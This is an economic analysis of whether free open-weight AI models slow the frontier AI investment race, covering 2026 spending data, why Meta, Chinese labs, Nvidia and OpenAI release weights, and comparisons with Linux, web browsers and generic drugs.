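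Funding has become harder to get. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Drawing on the Financial Times, Parekh lists project delays, public opposition and shaky investor confidence as causes. K3 came out between those dates, so the timing alone would also fit the view that free models leave labs unable to afford the race. Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, reports that financiers doubt the spending will pay off soon enough. Free models could reasonably cause that doubt, but so could the amount of borrowing.

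Even the richest companies now depend more on outside money. The five largest spenders are SpaceX and the four companies above. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five had negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more on capital than their operations brought in. Alphabet's debt had grown from about $16 billion to almost $100 billion in a year, and it had also sold new shares. Meta borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter and bought back no shares, according to Fortune (2026). Advertising profits still protect both companies, but less than they did in 2024. If free models persuade lenders that AI will earn less, construction could now slow more than it would have before.

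Share prices have fallen at times too. On October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about AI spending and a poor forecast from Intel. Shares in SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, had dropped below their IPO price by July, but their fall on July 17 followed a canceled rocket test. Anthropic still filed to sell shares in October, three months after K3 came out.

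William Blair's podcast discussed a report that American startups planning to publish weights were struggling to raise money because many venture capital funds already owned stakes in the leading closed labs. Those investors apparently believe that free models could reduce the value of their stakes, which is the second link in the calming argument, but here that belief made free models harder to fund.

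Anthropic's delay in training its next model doesn't count as evidence of deterrence either, since the company gave security and alignment as its reasons.

### How much deterrence the figures could hide

The spending record rules out the strongest version of the claim, that a free near-frontier model makes companies stop building. Alphabet increased its spending by more than it had expected after R1, and none of the four large companies clearly cut its underlying plans after K3. If free models deterred any spending, growth in demand over the same period more than offset the effect.

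The effect of free models on capital spending could still be large in dollars, because shortages of computing can hide it. Alphabet, for example, has said for several quarters that customers want more computing than it can supply. Contract backlogs and resale prices for used chips would probably show a change before annual capital spending does.

The comparisons also measure only how much each release surprised the companies. By April 2026 everyone who set a budget at Alphabet or Microsoft knew about R1 and knew that free models usually followed the frontier within months, so their plans already allowed for that. Even if K3 changed those plans very little, the existence of free models may have changed them a lot. The comparisons can't measure that effect, because there are no plans from a 2026 without free models to compare against.

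The reasons companies gave don't settle this either. They mostly mentioned customer demand, which would exist with or without a race. Pichai's remark about the frontier comes closest to describing a race, but it fits a commercial motive as well as a strategic one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training budgets would be better evidence, preferably with the sales forecasts their managers used to justify them.

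## Working out why trailing firms and states release models for free

Most companies that publish strong models are in the race themselves, and they publish when it helps them. Comparing Alphabet's plans before and after a free release ignores this, because it treats the release as an outside event. A company may give its model away because the leaders are so far ahead that it can't sell the model for much. Free releases would then tend to come when the leaders are already spending heavily, and someone who noticed the two together could wrongly conclude that free models speed up the race, when companies had released them because the race was already fast.

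The motives of trailing firms and states also help show how long they will keep releasing free models. This matters because a lab deciding whether to train a model for 2027 cares more about the free models it expects that year than about the ones customers can download today.

### When giving a model away pays

Two products are *complements* if people who use more of one want more of the other. A company that sells one gains when the other gets cheaper, because customers then want more of its product and have more money left to spend on it. AI models complement chips, cloud computing and any app that uses AI, so companies that sell those may want models to be cheap even if they make models themselves.

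Suppose a company has the second-best model and would earn $1 billion a year by selling it. It also has a large advertising business, and fears that the leading lab will use its profits to build a rival product. It should give the model away if

gain to its other business + (leader's loss × value of that loss to the company) > earnings given up

If free release adds $1.2 billion to the advertising business, that gain alone justifies it. If it adds only $0.7 billion, the company needs another $0.3 billion from weakening the leader. Suppose the free model costs the leader $4 billion, and the company expects each dollar the leader loses to save it 10 cents in future competition. The company then gains $0.4 billion from weakening the leader, so releasing the model still pays. The leader would need a much better reason to publish its best model, because it might give up $20 billion in sales and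 has no stronger rival to weaken.

How much a company gives up by publishing a model depends on what is already free. In the earlier revenue model, if a company's model is worth $12 a day to a customer and the best free one is worth $10, the company gives up $2 a day by publishing. Once someone else publishes a model worth $12, the company gives up nothing by publishing its own. One strong free release should therefore lead to others, and companies will probably publish models that free rivals have already matched and keep clearly better ones private.

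The benefits of releasing a model also shrink when customers can already download an equally good one. A second free model does little extra damage to the leader and hardly makes AI cheaper. A company that releases one anyway probably has another goal, such as getting developers to build on its design instead of a rival's.

### Meta's changes of direction

Meta launched its open-weight Llama models in February 2023. In April 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Mark Zuckerberg on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether he would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop. Zuckerberg said he would, "as long as it's helping us". He gave the example of Meta publishing its server and data center designs. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers made more of the equipment, and prices fell, which saved Meta billions of dollars. He hoped outsiders would likewise find cheaper ways to run Llama. If Meta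 spent $100 billion on AI and outsiders' improvements cut that by 10%, the savings would cover the $10 billion spent on the model.

Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on anyone else's model. Apple had stopped Meta from launching some features on phones, and he didn't want a few closed AI companies to have the same power. The Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had no cloud business through which to rent out its models. It therefore had less to lose by letting others host them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'Open Source' Evangelist* reports a less flattering explanation from doubters, who say Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field. Both explanations could easily be true.

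In the same interview Zuckerberg described when his reasoning would stop working. If the model became more of the product itself, he said, a company that published it would be "commoditizing yourself". Meta has since moved in that direction:

- In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported.
- In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model but promised open ones later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).
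- On October 12 it launched Muse Wonder, which it describes as competitive with the frontier, and kept it closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cited security and performance.

A long interview with Zuckerberg and Wang, *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), came out the same day and includes a chapter titled "Why the model is the product".

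Three days later Meta published Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. By then it had little to lose, because a customer who wanted a model as good as Muse Spark could probably already get one free. In a rough July ranking of developers by their best model, Interconnects put Meta sixth, behind Moonshot and Z.ai, which had each published their weights or promised to. Meta still kept some control through its license, which has "limited commercial terms". According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), these terms let many developers use the model for free, though evidently not all.

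Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that Meta makes no money directly from either its free model or Muse Wonder, and that the free model will be good enough for many businesses that might have paid for Muse Wonder. If he is right, Meta must expect to gain more from its apps, reputation or influence than it loses in those sales.

Zuckerberg gives a political reason for releasing models. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, he argued that the future is safest if many people have powerful AI and can check one another, and most dangerous if leading labs keep it for themselves. He may believe this, but it also suits Meta. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* notes that looser American rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight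 AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggests that Meta was also trying to regain momentum and reassure investors after disappointing models.

Judging by his essay, free models have not made Zuckerberg less eager to race. He wrote that AI companies copy innovations within months, but that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", and he warned against any policy that delays American models by a month or more. He plans to release some models for free and use the others to compete.

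### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

The Chinese developers have different businesses and probably different motives. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so at first it had less need to earn money from its models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that openness was more a cultural choice than a commercial one. He said that it earned respect and helped attract talented people, and that keeping a model closed would protect the company only for a while.

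Alibaba has a large cloud business, which earns money when customers run models on its computers. For years it published smaller versions of its Qwen models and sold access to the largest through its cloud. In July 2026, days after Moonshot announced K3, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The timing fits the prediction that free releases spread. Once customers could download K3, Alibaba could not charge much for access to a weaker model, but it could still rent out the chips to run one.

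Moonshot depends much more on model sales, which makes its openness harder to explain. It kept its early models closed and began publishing its main ones with Kimi K2 in July 2025, six months after DeepSeek's success with R1. A member of the K2 team wrote at the time that a closed K2 would have attracted far less attention, and that outsiders had adapted the published model for Apple computers within a day. Interconnects, whose author has visited several of the labs, argues that most Chinese developers want to build the best AI possible, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and first published their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area.

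Chinese labs lose fewer sales by publishing their models when they are short of chips. Suppose 5 million people want to subscribe to Kimi and Moonshot has enough chips to serve 1 million. If other companies host the model for the other 4 million, Moonshot loses no sales it could have made, and more people build products around Kimi. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, made this argument to Scientific American and pointed to the American export controls that limit the labs' access to advanced chips. But Moonshot could have charged more if all 5 million people had to compete for its 1 million places. The commercial restrictions in K3's license may be an attempt to keep some of that pricing power.

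Chan doesn't think the chip shortage fully explains why Chinese labs publish models. It can't explain why Meta does, since Meta has more computing power than any Chinese lab. Any lab might release models to help it recruit, but it could get much of that benefit by publishing research papers and keeping the weights private. For a new company, the need for attention seems a better explanation, since a business in Chicago is much more likely to try an unknown Chinese model if it can run the model on its own computers.

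Ideology is difficult to test as a motive because a trailing developer has only a second-best model to give away, whatever it believes. The real test would be whether it still released its best model after taking the lead, when it would have more to lose. DeepSeek has the strongest claim to this motive because it published R1 when it could have kept the model private and sold access, but the attention R1 received was also very valuable to the company.

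### Nvidia, the open-weights letter and OpenAI

Nvidia has the simplest commercial motive. It publishes open models called Nemotron, but it earns its money from chips. Suppose a chipmaker with sales of $200 billion a year spends $1 billion on free models. If it keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, the models need to raise sales by only 1% to pay for themselves. Nvidia also benefits from selling to thousands of businesses that run free models, because if three labs bought most of its chips, each could bargain for a discount or threaten to design its own.

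On July 24, 2026, as K3's weights were about to come out, a group of companies published an open letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open models too early. By August, more than 200 organizations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which sell chips, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power. Meta, SpaceX, OpenAI and many companies that buy AI to build into their own products also signed, but Anthropic and Apple did not.

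Most of the signers gain when models get cheaper, because they either buy models or sell what people need to run them. The letter advises businesses to keep frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and use cheaper ones elsewhere. It also defends distillation as a normal technique, but accepts that the law should deal with companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models.

OpenAI is the surprising signatory, since its income comes largely from model sales. A week earlier, OpenAI's Dean Ball had called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape" in the post that began the dispute over whether such models deter investment. But signing required little of OpenAI, and the letter includes no call for companies to publish their best models. Anthropic didn't sign, but that doesn't prove it wanted restrictions, because Amodei opposed banning Chinese open weights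 that same month.

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, but that changing this was not its highest priority. On August 5 it released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept it closed. Chinese developers had already published models about as good as gpt-oss, so OpenAI gave up few sales and gained a way to reach businesses that insist on running AI themselves. Meta followed almost the same schedule in October 2026, but launched its closed model first.

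### Xi's speech and the American response

Chinese companies had been releasing strong open models for years before the country's leaders took a clear public position on the practice. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the same week as the K3 announcement, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and for preventing "new historical injustice in AI", according to Scientific American. Interconnects interpreted the speech as a direct commitment to open models and to spreading AI around the world, and apparently the first public statement on the subject by a senior Chinese leader.

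A government can gain from free models in ways that a company can't. If businesses in Brazil or Indonesia build on Qwen, China gains influence over technical standards and perhaps goodwill, even if Alibaba earns nothing. Each of those businesses is also one fewer customer for an American lab. Export controls leave China short of chips, so it would struggle to supply the world with closed AI services anyway. Xi's speech doesn't show which of these reasons mattered, and open models were common in China before he endorsed them.

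American officials have considered several ways to keep Chinese models out. According to an Axios report quoted in Interconnects, in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a license for access. This was the proposal closest to sanctions. The department also circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. The White House considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Zuckerberg told the Financial Times in July 2026 that a ban was "not an effective solution" (Constantin, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models*).

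If free models do calm the race, a US ban on Chinese models would partly undo that by letting American labs charge more at home. How much more depends on which free models remain. Suppose a lab has 100 customers, 60 of them in the US, and its model is worth $15 a day to each. If they can all use a free Chinese model worth $10, the lab can charge $5 and earns $500 a day. If the US banned the Chinese model and had no free model of its own, the lab could charge American customers the full $15 while the other 40 still paid $5, and would earn $1,100. But if Meta had released a free model worth $9, the lab could charge Americans only $6 after the ban and would earn $560. Meta's Muse Spark Open may therefore have made a ban on Chinese models much less valuable to OpenAI and Anthropic.

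### The charge of dumping

Some American critics accuse China of *dumping* AI models. In trade law, an exporter dumps a product if it charges less abroad than at home, or less than the product costs to make. Moonshot charges nothing for K3's weights in China or abroad, so the accusation has to be about cost. Supplying another copy of the weights costs almost nothing, so a free download is below cost only if the price is supposed to cover research and training.

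The standard objection among economists to claims like this is that a company that sells at a loss to drive out rivals must later raise prices to recover its losses, and the plan fails if new rivals would then appear. Since a 1993 Supreme Court decision, American courts have required evidence in predatory pricing cases that the company was likely to recover its losses. Anti-dumping law has no such requirement, so the objection is mainly about whether dumping would make sense for the exporter.

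Losses from giving models away are unusually hard to recover later, because the developer can't take the free weights back. Suppose a Chinese lab loses $500 million a year for three years by releasing its models for free, then keeps the weights of its next model private and charges for access. The new model is worth $15 a day to each of a million customers. If no other model were available, the lab could charge the full $15 and recover its $1.5 billion in 100 days, ignoring the cost of running the model. But if its last free model is worth $13 a day to each customer, the lab can charge only $2 and needs 750 days.

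The obstacle shrinks as the old model ages. If a year later the lab has a model worth $30, and the free one is still worth $13, it can charge $17 for the new one. But this works only if the lab's rivals, both paid and free, have stopped improving their models. The strongest American labs show no sign of leaving the market, and Meta has just started publishing large models again.

A lab could recover the money in other ways, such as selling cloud services or products that use AI. In Interconnects' view, Chinese economic planners expect to build distribution first and make profits later, as they did with cars and solar panels. Chinese solar companies took most of the world market and drove many foreign manufacturers out, yet several of the largest still lost money in 2024 because they were competing so hard with one another. A government that wanted the industry for strategic reasons might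 accept that outcome. China could therefore still intend to displace American labs even if its own labs didn't recover their losses, although the policy would be expensive to continue.

### Do developers close their models when they catch up?

We should expect a developer to become less open as it approaches the frontier if it publishes models mainly to weaken the leaders or to get noticed, but not if it publishes them because it believes in openness.

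| Developer | Published | Kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | First models, 2023; Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | Mistral Large, February 2024 |
| Meta | Llama models from 2023; Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Muse Spark at launch, April 2026; Muse Wonder, October 2026 |
| Alibaba | Smaller Qwen models; Qwen 3.8 promised, July 2026 | Its largest models before then |
| Moonshot | Main models since Kimi K2, July 2025 | Early Kimi models |

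Mistral and Meta behaved largely as a competitive motive predicts. Mistral kept its best model closed when it was relatively close to the leaders, then released the best model of a later generation openly once free Chinese models had overtaken it. Meta kept Muse Wonder closed when, by its own account, it reached the frontier, and opened a weaker model the same week. Muse Spark fits this pattern less well, because Meta kept it closed at first even though it was not the best model available. Meta may have hoped to sell it, or wanted time to prepare a safer version.

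Moonshot is the main exception so far. It published the weights of K3.1 Pro 12 days after launch, about the same delay as with K3, even though the model came very close to the top in October. A company preparing to close its models could start by extending that delay to a month or two, during which customers would have to buy from it directly. There is no sign of that yet. But Moonshot is still short of chips and behind the leaders, so it still has its strongest reasons for publishing.

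Safety concerns could produce the same pattern as competition. A stronger model can do more damage if misused, so a careful developer would also close its models as they got better. It might publish them later because a model adds less danger once an equally capable one is free. The best way to tell the two motives apart would be to find a model that is commercially valuable but harmless, or dangerous but unprofitable, and see whether its developer releases it. Meta's public reasons for closing Muse Wonder include both security and performance, so they don't show which motive led to the decision.

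### How long free models will stay near the frontier

Each motive gives a different answer to this.

| Motive | What would end or weaken the supply |
|---|---|
| Selling a complement | Model sales become worth more to the developer than the business they support |
| Weakening a leader | The developer catches up, or the leader stops being a threat |
| Attention and adoption | Customers already know the developer, or its investors want profits |
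| Too few chips | The developer gets enough chips to serve its customers |
| Recruitment or ideology | Money runs out, or leading makes openness too expensive |
| National strategy | The government decides that open models are too dangerous or no longer useful |

Selling a complement is the motive likely to keep free models available for longest, since Nvidia and the cloud companies will benefit from cheap AI for as long as people need chips to run it. But this motive alone could leave the world with useful free models that are a year or two behind the frontier. A model that summarizes documents well can sell plenty of chips even if it is more than three months behind, and each step closer to the frontier costs more. Nvidia also has to be careful about taking business from the labs that buy its chips.

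The motives that best explain why free models are so close to the frontier are less likely to last. If Moonshot gets enough chips and loyal customers, it could earn much more from a closed model. American export controls may therefore help keep Chinese models open, although they also make those models harder to train. If the US relaxed the controls, Chinese labs might build stronger models but publish fewer of them.

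The supply of free models doesn't depend on one company, however. Suppose five developers can each build a near-frontier model, and each has a 50% chance of closing its models within two years. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five close is only about 3%. The decisions probably aren't independent, because one order from Beijing could stop several Chinese labs at once, and Interconnects expects the government to act if it found serious risks. Effective limits on distillation could also slow several developers together. But when one lab closes its models, the others have a reason to stay open, since users who want free weights will look for a new supplier.

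If developers close their models on reaching the frontier, free models will usually stay somewhat behind it. The best free model will come from whichever strong developer still benefits more from publishing than from selling. The leading labs will therefore have a few months to charge extra for each new model, which gives them an incentive to keep producing them. Free models would eliminate that period only if someone matched the leader and then gave the result away, and a company is least likely to do that when its model has just become valuable. A government might pay for such a release, but only if it cared more about denying the leader income than about keeping the best AI to itself.

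## Comparing AI with operating systems, browsers and generic drugs

Companies with expensive products have faced free or very cheap rivals before. Linux, a free operating system (the basic software that runs a computer's other programs), took customers from commercial systems. Microsoft gave away a web browser to beat a company that was trying to sell one. Makers of generic drugs sell cheap copies of a medicine once the inventor's legal protection ends. In these cases we can see what leading companies did with their research money over a decade or more, which the AI industry is too young to let us do. We can't use them to predict what OpenAI will do next year.

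### Linux against Unix and Windows

In the mid-1990s, Novell and companies that sold versions of the Unix operating system, such as Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, held most of the market for server software. The Unix companies usually sold it with their own expensive machines. Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, had published the first version of Linux in 1991, which worked much like Unix but ran on an ordinary PC. Bitzer and Schröder (2005), in *The Impact of Entry and Competition by Open Source Software on Innovation*, report that Linux grew from one user in 1991 to about 30 million in 2003. Linux and Microsoft's Windows NT each came to hold roughly 40% of the server market, while Unix and Novell lost market share.

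*The Open-Weight Squeeze*, a July 2026 briefing from the investment firm Catalyst Investors, describes Windows NT as commercial software that undercut Unix on price. Windows NT also ran on standard PC hardware, so customers who left Unix saved money on machines as well. The Unix companies would probably have lost much of their business even if Torvalds had never released Linux, just as the leading AI labs would still face cheap closed models if nobody published weights.

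People working for companies write most of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, though Linux is often pictured as the work of volunteers. The Linux Foundation's first study of who writes the kernel found that more than 70% of contributions came from people working for companies. In 2015 the foundation put the paid share of the work above 80%, up from 75% in an earlier report. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 227 employers behind the version that came out in February 2026. Intel's staff made 11.1% of the changes, Google's 7.7%, Red Hat's 5.8% and Microsoft's 3.0%. People with no employer made 3.9%, and volunteers would account for less than 14% even if everyone whose employer Corbet couldn't identify was a volunteer.

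Intel sells chips and Google rents out computers that run Linux, so both gain from a good free operating system, much as Nvidia gains from free AI models. They also share the cost of maintaining Linux. If that cost were $1 billion a year and each employer paid in proportion to the changes its staff made, Intel would pay about $110 million and get the whole system.

The Unix companies responded to Linux in different ways. IBM said it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001, and kept selling its own Unix. Sun kept investing in its version, Solaris. The 2005 release had diagnostic tools that many engineers thought were better than anything on Linux, and Sun published much of the code the same year. But Sun kept losing ground, and Oracle bought it in 2010. Sun seems to have tried to escape competition from free software by building something better, then found that too few customers would pay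 for the difference.

Microsoft took the threat seriously. One of its engineers wrote in a 1998 memo, quoted by Bitzer and Schröder, that open-source software was "a direct, short-term revenue and platform threat". The company's research and development spending still rose from about $3.8 billion in its 2000 financial year to about $8.7 billion in 2010. That total includes game consoles, office software and a search engine, so we can't tell from it how Linux affected spending on Windows.

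Bitzer and Schröder looked at release dates instead, reasoning that customers won't install a new version unless it is clearly better. The gap between major versions of Windows shrank from five years in the early 1990s to one year by 2001, which they took as a sign that competition from free software goes with more innovation. This evidence is weak. Windows 95, 98 and ME were for home and office PCs, where Linux had few users. After their data ends, the next consumer version, Windows Vista, didn't come out until January 2007, although Linux was a much stronger rival by then. Their theoretical model also links competition to more innovation, but it assumes that software makers compete on technology and not on price, so it leaves out the income a company loses when a rival's product is free.

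Linux was just as free on desktop PCs, but it hardly hurt Microsoft there. Microsoft supplied more than 90% of the operating systems for PCs with Intel-compatible chips throughout the 1990s, and by the end of that decade more than 70,000 programs ran on Windows. Someone who switched to Linux saved the price of Windows but could no longer run most of those programs. Microsoft spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year persuading programmers to keep writing for Windows, which protected its profits but did little to advance the technology. A lab could respond to free models the same way, by making its product harder to leave instead of training a better model sooner.

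AI customers are harder to keep because switching models can take a single line of code, as Catalyst Investors points out. Catalyst expects the labs to end up like Windows NT on servers, with a large business that can never charge much because a free alternative is always available. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the labs. NT was a cheap newcomer that gained when server prices fell, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell the expensive product, as the Unix companies did. For now, the expensive product still earns well. By Catalyst's figures, Anthropic handled about 12% of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026 and collected close to 46% of the revenue. Catalyst prefers to invest in companies that supply or build on AI models, so it isn't a neutral judge of the labs' prospects.

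Much of the profit that Unix lost went to companies that run or support free software for others. In 2019, IBM paid $34 billion for Red Hat, which sold support for Linux. *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI* (Gee, 2026) describes the same shift in databases, where some of the money that customers once paid Oracle for licenses now goes to Amazon for running MySQL, which is free. Stout had this pattern in mind when he compared open models with Linux. Total investment in computing grew enormously while the Unix business shrank.

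The comparison with AI is weakest on the cost of keeping up. When Intel improves one part of Linux and Google improves another, both changes go into the same system. By contrast, Catalyst Investors estimate that staying three months behind the frontier costs an AI developer tens of millions of dollars in training for every generation. Gee responds that several independent labs, each working under different constraints and publishing the results, will try more approaches than one closed lab can, which should help good methods spread. But each lab still has to pay for its own training, because labs like Moonshot and DeepSeek can't combine their separately trained weights into one better model.

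Gee also lists the conditions under which open software has tended to win. It has to be reliable enough for the job, run on standard hardware, cost about a tenth as much as its rival, and match that rival on the work customers care about. Customers must also choose mainly on something other than the software itself, such as support. Kimi K3 met only some of these conditions in July 2026. It was good enough for a lot of office work, but it needed scarce hardware and cost far more than a tenth of the price of the best closed models.

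### Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome

Netscape released its Navigator browser in December 1994, and it soon became by far the most used browser. Microsoft worried mainly about Windows, which customers bought because most programs ran on nothing else. Navigator ran on more than fifteen operating systems, so a program that ran inside it would work on any of them. In May 1995 Bill Gates warned Microsoft's executives that Netscape's strategy was to "commoditize the underlying operating system".

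Microsoft staff had considered charging for Internet Explorer, but the company gave the browser away. The judge in the government's later antitrust case against Microsoft found that it did so mainly to protect Windows. Microsoft spent heavily on the browser while Netscape was a threat and very little afterwards.

| Period | Main rival | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1995 | Netscape | Had five or six developers working on the browser |
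| 1995–1999 | Netscape | Spent more than $100 million a year, and had more than 1,000 developers by 1999 |
| 2001–2004 | Almost none | Disbanded the team soon after releasing version 6 |
| 2005–2006 | Firefox | Announced version 7 and released it |

The spending worked. Internet Explorer's first version was clearly worse than Navigator, but by late 1997 about as many reviewers preferred it as preferred Navigator. Microsoft also gave other companies valuable favors for promoting its browser, sometimes on the condition that they stop promoting Netscape's.

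Netscape needed income from its software, unlike Microsoft's browser team. In January 1998 it made Navigator free and promised to publish the code, and in November AOL agreed to buy the company. A free browser from a rich company had helped push Netscape, an independent developer, out of the lead, as the Chinese price war later did to 01.AI. Microsoft's distribution deals also contributed a lot to Netscape's decline.

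After beating Netscape, Internet Explorer had almost the whole market. *Internet Explorer Has Officially Retired* (2021), by Slivka, who started the Internet Explorer team, puts its peak share at 95% in 2004. Creative Bloq's *Dean Hachamovitch*, an interview with a later head of the team, gives about 96% in 2002. By Bitzer and Schröder's dates, Microsoft never went more than 14 months between major versions from 1995 to 1998. (Their dates don't support their claim that the gaps got steadily shorter.) Microsoft released version 6 in 2001 and the next major version five years later.

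Microsoft may have had other reasons for stopping. Hachamovitch told Creative Bloq that security hadn't been as critical an issue in 2001, and that the team had mainly been maintaining the existing version. A better browser would also have made web programs more attractive, and those programs didn't need Windows. Once it had beaten Netscape, Microsoft had some reason to leave the browser as it was.

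Firefox, which was also free and grew out of the code Netscape had published, ended the pause. People downloaded version 1.0 about 5.6 million times in the two weeks after its release in November 2004, according to Bitzer and Schröder. Three months later Microsoft announced a new version in *IE7*, a post on the browser team's blog, and said customers wanted better security, sooner. Gates later admitted that Microsoft had been too slow, according to InformationWeek's *Gates Vows A New Internet Explorer Every Year--Or More*. By March 2006 Microsoft was already planning two more versions after the seventh, eWEEK reported in *Microsoft Readies Next Two Versions of Internet Explorer* (2006).

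Version 7 came out in October 2006, six days before Firefox 2.0. But Microsoft didn't keep Gates's promise of yearly versions. Version 8 took almost another two and a half years, according to the dates in TechRepublic's *From 1990s Internet Explorer to Microsoft Edge*. Still, a free rival had made Microsoft faster, and probably more careful too, because users could see the security problems and could now switch browsers.

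When Google released Chrome in 2008, it earned most of its money from advertising next to search results, so it gained whenever a faster browser got people to use the web more. Google also had reason to avoid depending on Microsoft. In 2006 it had complained to antitrust officials that Internet Explorer 7 favored Microsoft's own search engine. Gee explains Android, Google's free phone operating system, in a similar way: Apple controlled the iPhone and could keep raising the fee it charged Google to be the default search engine, so Google paid for an alternative.

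Chrome became the most popular browser by late 2012. Slivka recounts that in early 2020 Microsoft dropped its own technology and switched its newer browser, Edge, to the free code behind Chrome. Most of the profit from browsers had shifted to search advertising.

This history comes unusually close to isolating the effect of rivalry. Microsoft had a thousand people working on its browser when Netscape was a threat, and disbanded the team when no competitor was close. The browser was free both times, so price can't explain the difference. A company can race hard for something other than income from the product.

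Microsoft, however, was still protecting its income from Windows. The case therefore applies best to companies like Alphabet and Meta, which have large businesses that a rival's AI could threaten. OpenAI and Anthropic look more like Netscape, because they need people to pay for the product itself. Browsers were also cheap to develop, since $100 million was about half of one percent of Microsoft's revenue in 1999. But AI costs so much that even the richest companies now rely partly on outside money, so they can't ignore income from AI for as long.

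Firefox is a better precedent for the view that free rivals make leaders invest more. But Microsoft had been doing almost nothing to improve its browser, so it could easily do more. The leading AI labs were already competing hard with one another before free models came close to theirs.

### Generic drugs

A drug patent lasts 20 years from the application. Companies usually apply long before they can sell the drug, so testing and approval use up many of those years. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company that wants to sell a generic copy in the United States has to show that the copy acts in the body in the same way as the original, but doesn't have to repeat the expensive trials that proved the drug safe and effective.

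The same law also protects inventors by barring sales of generic versions of a new chemical drug for five years after its approval, regardless of its patents. After that, generic makers can either wait for the patents to expire or argue that they are invalid or don't cover the copy. A successful challenger competes only with the original drug for six months before other generics can enter. In *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins (2014) report that the number of such challenges rose from one in 1994 to 230 in 2010.

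*Paying off the Competition* (Li, Lo and Thakor, 2021) studies how some drug companies have paid generic makers to stay out of the market for longer. An AI lab could hardly do the same, because it would have to pay every developer who might publish a strong model, and it couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded.

The first generic usually sells at a moderate discount. Once half a dozen makers compete, the price can fall by more than 80%. Generics made up 43% of American prescriptions in 1996 and 72% in 2008.

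Branstetter and colleagues asked whether drug companies responded by starting fewer new projects. They followed companies from 1998 to 2010 across markets such as diuretics and beta blockers. For each company and market, they counted each new compound when it first appeared in laboratory testing or in the first, small trials on people. They measured generic competition as generics' share of the combined doses of generics and the company's own drugs in that market. A 10% rise in this share could be a change from 50% to 55%.

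In the main estimate, a company that faced 10% more generic competition in a market started 6.7% fewer projects there.

Another possible explanation is failing research. If a company's research on heart drugs dries up, it will start fewer projects on them, and generics will take over that market as its old patents expire with no new drugs to replace them. Generic competition would then result from the failing research rather than cause it. To address this, the economists also looked at changes in competition that came from legal challenges to patents. New court decisions and regulations had made these challenges much more common, for reasons that had little to do with the success of any one company's research. Generic makers still chose which patents to challenge, so this only partly solves the problem.

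| Method or group of drugs | Fall in new projects when generic competition rises 10% |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6.7% |
| Simpler linear version of the main estimate | 3.3% |
| Using legal challenges | 12.5% to 13.9% |
| Using legal challenges and each company's previous output | 3.0% to 3.6% |
| Only the most novel drugs | 6.0% |
| All companies in a market added together | 1.1% |

The estimates vary widely, but all are negative. An earlier version of the paper, *Starving (or Fattening) the Golden Goose*, put the main figure at 7.9% and the figure for first-in-class drugs at 4.6%. The estimate for whole markets is the smallest and the least statistically certain. It may be small because some companies take up work that others drop, in which case generics change who does the research more than how much gets done.

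Companies that had recently launched the most drugs in a market hardly cut back there, so most of the fall came from weaker companies. This matches the theory that competition discourages firms that are behind. It also suggests that free AI models are more likely to make a trailing lab give up than to slow the leader.

Generic competition had no clear effect on drugs that had already reached larger trials, probably because companies had spent so much on them that they preferred to finish. A lab halfway through an expensive training run would probably finish it too. If free models deter frontier investment, labs may first respond by not starting some projects, which outsiders rarely hear about.

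Some of the research moved to products that were harder to copy. As generic competition rose, companies developed more biologics (drugs made of large, complex molecules) relative to ordinary chemical drugs. During the period studied, American law had no simple route for approving copies of biologics. An AI lab under pressure from free models might similarly put more effort into work that those models do badly, such as scientific computing.

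The total number of new compounds in early development rose over the period, which could mean that generics only redirected research. But the total might have risen more without generics. The study compares companies that faced more generic competition with companies that faced less, so it wouldn't detect a reduction that affected all of them equally. It also leaves out companies with no drug on the market yet, so it provides little evidence about startups.

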